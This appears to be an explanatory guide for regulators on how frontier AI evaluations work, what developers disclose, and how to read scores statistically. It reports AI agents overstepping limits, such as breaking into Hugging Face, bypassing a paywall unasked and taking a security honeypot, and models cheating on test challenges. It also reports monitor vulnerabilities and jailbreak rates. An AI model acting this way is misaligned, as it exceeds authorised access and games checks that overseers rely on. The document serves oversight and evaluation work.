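# AI Model Evaluations for Regulators: What They Show and Which Oversight Roles Are Realistic

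## What an AI model evaluation is and who carries one out

An AI model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Companies that build large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run many of these tests on each new model. They publish some of the results in a system card, a technical document that accompanies the release. Governments care most about tests for severe harm, which check whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or act outside its developers' control. Private and governmental testers outside the companies also run evaluations. Companies and governments already base decisions about releasing models partly on evaluation results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent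 experts.

### Why a developer has to test its own model

Conventional software follows instructions that an engineer wrote and can read, whereas a modern AI model develops its abilities through training, without anyone writing instructions for them. The developer collects a large body of text, images and other data, then runs a process that adjusts the model's weights, which are billions or trillions of internal numbers, so that its outputs better fit the training objective. The developer chooses the data and the objective, but has to find out after training what abilities the model has.

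Those abilities are hard to predict for several reasons. A training objective such as guessing the next word of a text captures only part of what the developer wants, which is usually a truthful and useful product. The safety training that follows may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs, such as requests in a language that was rare in the training data. Inspecting the weights is rarely conclusive, because a model spreads information across them so widely that researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Regulators in mature safety-critical industries can often demand a numerical reliability figure, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that computer scientists cannot yet supply one for an AI system.

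The breadth of these models makes testing harder still. When a system does a single job, such as ranking job applications, the tester knows what will go in and what the output is for, and a second tester can repeat the test. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts such systems with general-purpose models, whose inputs and uses have no such limits. Evaluators of those models test broad abilities such as reasoning, or use scenarios that represent the uses they can foresee, which leaves unforeseen uses untested.

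### Three kinds of test

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, offers an example of each kind of test that a regulator will meet.

A capability evaluation measures whether a model can perform a task. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because the training data might have included material about those flaws, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Other capability evaluations measure what people can do with a model's help. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had non-experts write a laboratory protocol for recovering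 a virus, some using frontier models and others using only the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI.

A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from another hacking test and added a "honeypot", a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol took this opportunity in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Both models ran without the protections that OpenAI applies in its products, so the figures reflect the models' own inclinations under test conditions and are a poor guide to how often customers would see such conduct. In a later clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that finding no failures in its tests does not establish reliability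 in other settings.

Evaluators have put less work into measuring models' tendencies than their abilities. In the experiments in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), models with similar abilities differed in traits such as risk aversion, which led to predictable differences in their performance. So a regulator who knows only that a model can break into a server does not know whether it is likely to try.

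A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model prevent misuse. Testers play the attacker and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That result covers only the model's own refusals, not the additional layer of software that screens conversations. Safeguards can improve a great deal without becoming secure. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. Its testers still found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

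The same model can give very different test results depending on which safeguards are on. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, lacks those safeguards. A test of dangerous ability needs something like the second form, because a refusal can look like inability. On one set of questions about the practical knowledge behind biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's human-expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate, the score rose to 90%.

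### Safety frameworks and audits

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules about which test results trigger which precautions. Its core is usually a series of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security and monitor use. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at that level.

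Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They cover similar dangers but prescribe different responses. In the versions compared in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta's rules forbade the release of a high-risk model, while Microsoft's called for further review and mitigation. The frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation or nuclear power. The developer also sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. The report found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

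An audit addresses that gap. It is an outside check of a developer's claims, practices or legal compliance, and it may or may not include testing the model. In *AI System Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) said an audit should at least be able to validate a developer's claims about a system's performance and limits, and about the controls that govern it. For example, OpenAI stated that it paused internal work with Astra wherever the new security controls were missing. No test of Astra could confirm this, so an auditor would have to look at records and talk to staff.

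### From training to release

Developers test a model at several points in its life, and a government can step in at each of them.

The first long stage is pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data for weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then adapt the model for use through post-training, for example by rewarding good outputs, and alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

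Lawmakers can use computing power as a measure at this stage. Several laws, among them California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate the number before the model is tested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "frontier models" for the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of how many operations their training took. It treats thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and advises policymakers to be ready to replace the measure itself as well as update the number. There is already reason to do so, because developers now gain much of their progress by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which a count of training operations misses.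 They can also pass a larger model's abilities to a smaller one at a fraction of the original cost through distillation, which trains the smaller model on the larger one's outputs.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some model training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its systems. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after new internal tests, it could no longer rule out the Critical level. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter controls and promised to work with government agencies on testing. OpenAI presented these steps as applications of its own framework. A government that wanted to influence decisions at this stage could require developers to report such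 a finding promptly, or to halt work until adequate controls were in place.

The next stage is internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model, often before the public sees it. OpenAI's staff use Astra models as coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra first had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it stays within its authorised scope. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period, with monitors that alert people who can stop a task. OpenAI reasoned that a model with strong hacking skills could cause damage through its own unauthorised actions, inside the company as well as outside, even without a malicious customer. Rules that apply only from public release do not cover this stage, which is also the one outsiders know least about.

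Outside organizations tested Astra before its release. Irregular, a private security laboratory, measured its hacking skills, and UK AISI studied abilities that could help it evade monitoring. An internal advisory group then made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, initially limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group. At this stage, a government could require its own test or make release depend on its permission.

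Testing continues after release because users find new uses and new jailbreaks. OpenAI revised Astra's system card several times in September, once to correct health-test scores after a misconfiguration. At this stage, a government can collect incident reports and order a developer to change or withdraw a model that runs on the developer's own computers. It cannot recall an open-weight model, because people may already have downloaded the weights.

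### Testers and regulators

Developers carry out most evaluations. They have the best access to the models and the strongest interest in the outcome. Private evaluators test models from outside. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the best known, is a non-profit that studies how long and complex a task AI systems can complete on their own. In September 2026, Anthropic said METR's tests of Anthropic's latest models were consistent with one of the company's own risk assessments. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, had tested more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased,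 according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, the bloc's main AI law.

The public bodies on this list do different jobs. UK AISI and CAISI are testing institutes. They employ or call on people who can examine a model, but they depend on developers' cooperation for access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and that its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remain in force in revised form. NIST describes the product improvements that follow from this work as voluntary. UK AISI likewise says developers ["continue to work with us"](#) because its tests are rigorous.

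An institute in this position can find a serious flaw but have no power to make the developer fix it. It may also run short of time. UK AISI had a limited period to test Astra and could not complete its tests of how well monitors would follow the model through long tasks.

A regulator, by contrast, can demand documents, impose penalties or, where the law allows, keep a product off the market, but it may employ nobody who can test a model. California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, runs a law office without a testing laboratory. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began on August 2, 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the experts' report of the same name. A regulator without testers has to borrow them from an institute, hire private evaluators or trust the developer's own results. A government could combine testing and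 enforcement in one body, but it would have to give that body both legal authority and scarce technical staff.

Four oversight roles follow from these arrangements. A government can require developers to report their test results, safety frameworks and serious incidents. It can test models with its own staff. It can leave the testing to private evaluators and supervise them, deciding who is competent and independent enough. It can also restrict a model by delaying its release, attaching conditions to its use or ordering its withdrawal.

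## What developers know that regulators do not

All four roles depend on information that developers have first. A regulator cannot delay a model without knowing that it exists, or judge a test result without knowing how hard the testers tried. Developers know more than governments about unreleased models and how staff use them, unpublished test results, failed safeguards, near misses, and how fast the technology is improving. They have good reasons to keep some of this private. There is also much that developers do not know themselves, and disclosure rules cannot provide that information.

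### Unreleased models and their use inside the company

Developers normally describe a model publicly when they release it. Before then, apart from what reporting laws require, only the company and the people it chooses to tell know what the model can do and what work staff give it. That work can be substantial. Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

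In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said these systems were far more capable than anything on sale, and that the most advanced were difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even during internal tests (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*). Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training stronger models.

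OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. So if a company responds to danger by withholding a model, regulators may have less say over that model.

The employees' accounts are anonymous, and "impossible to control" could mean anything from ignoring an instruction to breaking out of a sealed test environment. Officials would need the test records to find out which. The accounts are partly supported by the work of METR, the non-profit evaluator, which spent much of the autumn studying Anthropic's internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates on which models became available to most employees. So staff were using newer models than the public ones. But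 METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself, so its work cannot confirm what the employees said about control.

Outsiders know even less about models that a company has not begun to train. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had moved the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that he said no specific incident had prompted the decision. More than 100 technical employees were to move from capability work to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January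 disappointed him. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also mentions a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve future ones.

A regulator who read the essay would have learned a great deal, but only because Amodei chose to write it, and would have had no independent way to check it. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a member of Parliament asked about the delay. Chris Elmore, answering for the UK Foreign Office, said that the government was monitoring developments closely and that UK AISI tests the most capable models "prior to their deployment". Those tests come too late to inform a decision about whether to start training, and they may miss a model that the developer never intends to sell.

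### Test results and the effort behind them

A system card includes only some of the scores the developer measured. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a small number of its own tests. An outside body's evaluation can therefore rest mainly on the developer's information. METR disclosed this reliance and that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text.

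A summary may also hide how weak the evidence is. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk from automated AI research was low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey. In an earlier version of its review, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

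Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about a staff survey in one of Anthropic's system cards. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, wanted to know what the question was and how long people spent answering it. Competitors probably could not profit from the answers, and some of the information gap exists because nobody with authority has asked.

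Developers also know far more than readers of their results about elicitation, the effort testers make, through prompts, tools or extra training, to bring out a model's full ability. A low score may mean that the model cannot do a task, or that the testers gave up early. The developer knows how many attempts the testers made, which tools the model had, and whether they tested a version that refuses dangerous requests. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it sent the company an "assurance checklist" of questions. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), but METR still had to trust that the answers were true. A regulator could use much the same checklist and, unlike a non-profit, penalize false answers.

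Developers have the least incentive to publish failures of their own safeguards, yet some do. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens conversations for dangerous content, and revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. The company had not previously noticed the gap, according to a security commentary also called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi thought the company had revealed many things it did not have to, some of them alarming, and was moderately reassured "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

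That presumption is a weak basis for regulation. Suppose a second developer publishes twenty pages and mentions no safeguard failures. An official cannot tell whether the developer had fewer failures, looked less carefully or left them out, and may treat the more candid company as the more dangerous one.

### Near misses

In a near miss, a model or a safeguard fails but does no serious harm, because of luck or because somebody steps in. Near misses are valuable to a regulator because they show how an accident could happen before one does. They are also easy to keep quiet, since there may be no victim to complain.

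OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. This was much more serious than a near miss, and it was hard to contain because it involved a second company. Even so, officials were left with basic questions. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the UK's AI minister what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

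The public learns about smaller events more haphazardly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), published on a site that tracks AI incidents, links to two of them. In one, Claude was working on an internal statistics project at Anthropic when it bypassed a paywall, without being asked, to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia. Anthropic confirmed this to Axios and said that Claude had not accessed any individual voter records. In the other, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. The first case became public through a journalist, and the second because OpenAI had let outsiders in. A regulator could not use either route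 to find out how many similar events there have been.

### The pace of progress

Regulators need to know how fast models are improving, because a test or legal threshold that seems adequate now may be useless within months. Outsiders can measure this to some extent. The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures of AI capability it examined. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But Epoch could not determine a precise rate, and outsiders can learn little from such measurements about why progress sped up.

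The cause matters because progress could feed on itself if AI systems are doing more of the research that produces better AI systems. In July 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate from outside how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers, based on the growth in their code output. One version of the calculation assumed that AI helps more with low-stakes code than with important code, and gave a figure between 2.33 and 2.66. METR gave several reasons why this could be too high. For example, AI-written code might be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job, or might serve purposes too minor for anyone to have bothered with before. Anthropic's internal data could have settled at least some of these doubts.

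Anthropic then let METR see such data. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside account so far of how fast a frontier developer is progressing.

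METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

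METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

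A rate of 1.1 would be hardly any acceleration, so the benchmark figures alone do not establish a doubling. METR's judgement also rests on other evidence, most of which the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. METR had kept the right to tell readers that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so it could name the kinds of evidence that were missing. These included estimates of algorithmic progress (how much training methods have improved) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

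Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have been useful a month later, when Amodei announced that he was moving staff towards alignment.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. This factor compares the company's work with what it would achieve without AI, whereas METR's doubling compares two periods. The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's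 leading indicators.

METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, and the public sentence may have been true, but it omitted Anthropic's own doubt about which side of the line it was on. That doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A regulator would do better to ask a developer for its estimate and the range around it than for a statement that it is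 below a line.

### What developers do not know either

Full disclosure would not have given officials a firm number. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR said that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even when staff work faster, as Brinsa points out, an experiment that takes only an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

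A test can also saturate, meaning that the model gets nearly everything right and the score no longer shows the limit of its ability. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes this happening to the company's best task-based tests of automated research. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. A regulator who demanded all of those scores would learn little from them.

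Anthropic did not know about the eleven-month gap in its classifiers, but it could have found it by looking. A duty to report known problems does not help in such cases and could make matters worse, because a company can avoid awkward reports by investigating less. Regulators can reduce that temptation by requiring developers to look for problems, for instance by checking at set intervals that each safeguard is working and recording the result.

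Other questions have no answer yet. According to Faisal, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have not found reliable technical ways to control their strongest models. Developers can usefully disclose how unsure they are and where their own experts disagree. Decisions about what to allow in the meantime have to be made without the facts that would settle them.

### How much secrecy is justified

Some details are dangerous to share with almost anyone. A working jailbreak would directly help an attacker, as would the two unreported browser flaws that Astra found during OpenAI's tests. Publishing a test's questions can also spoil the test, because the next model may train on them. These are strong reasons for secrecy, but they apply only to a narrow range of material. To judge whether a model is dangerous, most officials need the score, the human baseline and an account of which safeguards were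 on. They can leave the sensitive details to a few specialists.

Security is a good reason to withhold descriptions of how a company guards its weights or monitors its agents, but often only temporarily. Once OpenAI has patched a vulnerability in its monitoring system, for example, a description of that vulnerability is much less useful to an attacker. A regulator could therefore accept a delay with a fixed end date instead of a permanent redaction.

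Trade secrecy is the hardest reason for withholding information to assess, and it is the reason Anthropic gave. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked the company for METR's complete report or an explanation of each redaction. Anthropic refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that a case against publication does not rule out confidential disclosure to a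 committee, and asked to receive the report in confidence by December 11.

Anthropic's argument against publication is strong. A rival could use a list of bottlenecks to decide where more spending would help it most. Amodei also wants the industry to slow down for safety reasons, and publishing ways to speed up research would do the opposite. But the same reasoning will always apply most strongly to the evidence that best shows how fast AI is improving. Companies have been more open on other subjects. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Developers seem to tolerate public findings about danger when those findings are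 of little use to competitors.

Developers would find it hard to justify withholding some facts on any of these grounds when a regulator asks in confidence. These facts include the existence of a model, the date staff began to use it, the number and severity of safeguard failures, and the range around an estimate. Rivals could learn from a high benchmark score that such a level is within reach, but only if the score leaked.

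It also matters who decides what to redact. In its assessment of research speed, METR could describe the redactions but not overrule them. When Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it showed METR the unredacted text, and METR (2026) reviewed both the argument and the redactions. A regulator could require this kind of outside review and give the reviewer's objections some legal effect.

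Byrne is right that confidential disclosure is a separate question from publication, but a parliamentary committee is not well suited to receiving technical secrets. Committees do much of their work in public. For example, Onwurah told the minister that she intended to publish both her letter and his answer. A technical body with secure systems and staff who can interpret the evidence would be a better recipient. Governments that run classified tests already handle material at least as sensitive.

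Even there, people can pass on secrets when they take other jobs. In the same letter, Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford, the chair of the UK research funding agency ARIA, taking a senior role at Anthropic while keeping his public post, and asked what would prevent commercially valuable information from being shared. METR disclosed that one member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. A developer asked to open its records to officials can fairly demand rules on where those officials may work next.

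## How to read an evaluation report

An official reading a system card or an institute's report can check six things in order: which version of the model the testers used, what tasks they set, how hard they worked to bring out its ability, what they compared the score with, how uncertain the score is, and what claim about risk someone bases on it. The order is useful because a mistake in an early item undermines the later ones. For example, a precise score with a careful human baseline is of little value if the testers measured a version of the model that nobody will use.

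### Version, tasks, effort and baseline

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, saving successive versions called checkpoints. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10. There was no new product launch to signal to an official relying on the first report that it was out of date.

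*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, covers whether the tested version differs from the released one and whether the testers also evaluated earlier versions but left out the results. Otherwise, a developer who tests five versions could publish only the most convenient score. The reader also needs to know which safeguards were on during testing.

The tasks come next, because two tests of "cybersecurity" can measure very different things. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a hidden string of text by exploiting a weakness in a small system, while in a cyber range it has to get through a whole simulated network. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, but the same checkpoint finished only three of ten runs of The Last Ones, a cyber range that required it to chain together 32 steps without help.

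The reader should also find out how the testers checked each success. AISI looked for cheating in such challenges and found that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that finds the hidden string through a forbidden shortcut may lack the skill the task was meant to measure, and someone has to read the records of the runs to find out whether it took one.

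The third item is elicitation. Besides the number of attempts and the tools, the reader should check how much computing the model could do on each attempt. Testers usually measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. For its measure of long-term trends, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the cap the newest models succeed too often for the measure to work. The low cap lets AISI compare models over time, but the results understate what the models can do. An official who wants to know whether a model could carry out an attack should look for results from tests with a high token limit.

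A score also needs a baseline for comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, points out that some developers describe a model as "above human average" without making clear how expert those humans were, and that others give no human comparison. A model that beats first-year students at virology is much less worrying than one that beats virologists. Even a good baseline may be based partly on estimates. For its trend measure, AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others.

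Testers can use an earlier model as the baseline instead. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Such a comparison shows how much has changed, provided both models had the same budget and tools. It does not show whether either model is dangerous, because both could be far below or far above the level that would cause concern.

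### How much of a score is luck

Testers make a limited number of attempts, so chance affects the result. Two illustrations with invented numbers show by how much.

In the first illustration, testers let a model try 50 times to break into a system, and it fails every time. If the tries are independent and each has the same chance of success, p, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. This equals 5% when p is about 5.8%, which is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate were any higher, 50 failures in 50 tries would occur less than 5% of the time.

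A model can be dangerous even if its success rate is well below that bound. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 50 tries about 61% of the time, since 0.99^50 is about 0.61. Given 100 tries, the same model would succeed at least once about 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^100 is about 0.63. Attackers who can run a model cheaply may make far more than 100 tries. To bring the upper bound below 1%, testers would need about 300 tries with no successes.

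The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence if the tries are not independent. When a model fails 50 times because the same tool was missing, the testers have learned little more than they would have from one try. In OpenAI's honeypot test, Astra took the forbidden opportunity in none of its runs, but how reassuring this is depends on the number of runs and how much they varied.

The second illustration compares two models that each attempt 100 tasks. One solves 40 and the other 50. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the 10-point difference, so it runs from roughly −4 to +24 points. The second model could be much better or slightly worse. If each model attempted 400 tasks and solved the same percentages,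 the interval would narrow to about +3 to +17 points, and the testers could reasonably say the second model was better at tasks of this kind. If both models attempt the same tasks, comparing their results task by task usually narrows the interval further.

The same arithmetic helps show which differences in real results could be due to luck. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The difference is 23 percentage points, with an interval of about 15 to 31, so luck is unlikely to explain it. On The Last Ones, the older Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in three of 10 runs and the newer one in six. That difference is 30 points, with an approximate interval of −12 to +72, so those runs alone do not establish that the newer checkpoint was better.

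Small gaps near the top of a ranking deserve the most suspicion. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts GPT-5.5 "ahead" of Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks, with 71.4% against 68.6%. Those tasks are only part of a suite of 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. Running each task several times reduces the effect of chance on its result, but a slightly different choice of tasks could still reverse the order.

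An interval covers only the sources of error included in its calculation. In its work on trends, AISI warned that it had only six tasks that would take a human eight hours or more, and few records of how long humans took on them. It estimated that, before Mythos Preview, the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. When it repeated the calculation leaving out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A regulator can ask a developer for the same kind of check.

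AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also a good example of how to word a result. AISI estimated that the model would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's own set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, and to tasks that resemble those in its suite. Without these qualifications, the result would read "the model can do 16 minutes of expert hacking", which is a much bigger claim.

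### From a score to a claim about harm

Officials seldom need the score for its own sake. They want to know whether a model will cause harm, and several statements lie between the two. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model solves 2 of 50 hacking tasks and its developer concludes that releasing it would add little to the risk of serious cyberattacks. The argument goes like this:

1. The model solved 2 of the 50 tasks. This assumes that the testers recognised every genuine solution and rejected every false one.
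2. It would solve about 4% of similar tasks under the same conditions. This assumes that the 50 tasks are typical of their kind and numerous enough to limit the effect of luck.
3. Nobody could get it to do much better. This assumes that the testers tried as hard, and as skilfully, as a determined attacker would.
4. It could not carry out the real attacks that the tasks represent. This assumes that a model which fails the tasks would fail at the real thing too.
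5. It could not help with any other serious cyberattack. This assumes that the developer has thought of every important way to use the model for one.
6. Releasing it would add little to the risk. This assumes that the released version and its tools match what the testers used, and that other people will not soon add better tools.

Each statement is stronger than the one before, and only the first describes what happened in the test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on the assumptions behind the third, fourth and fifth statements, which it calls adequate capability elicitation, proxy task validity and comprehensive threat modelling. Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit.

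Testers cannot let a model attack a real hospital, so they use a safer proxy task. A developer can infer safety from a model's failure on the proxy only if success on it is necessary for success at the real attack. Otherwise, a model that could carry out the attack by another route might fail the test and still be dangerous. Inferring danger from success requires the proxy to be about as hard as the real attack.

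Cyber tests often fall short on that second point. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models against active defenders, because many existing tests have none. An undefended network is easier to attack, so a model's success there is less alarming than it looks. Failure there is somewhat more reassuring, though a simulated network may also lack the careless employees whom a real attacker would try to trick.

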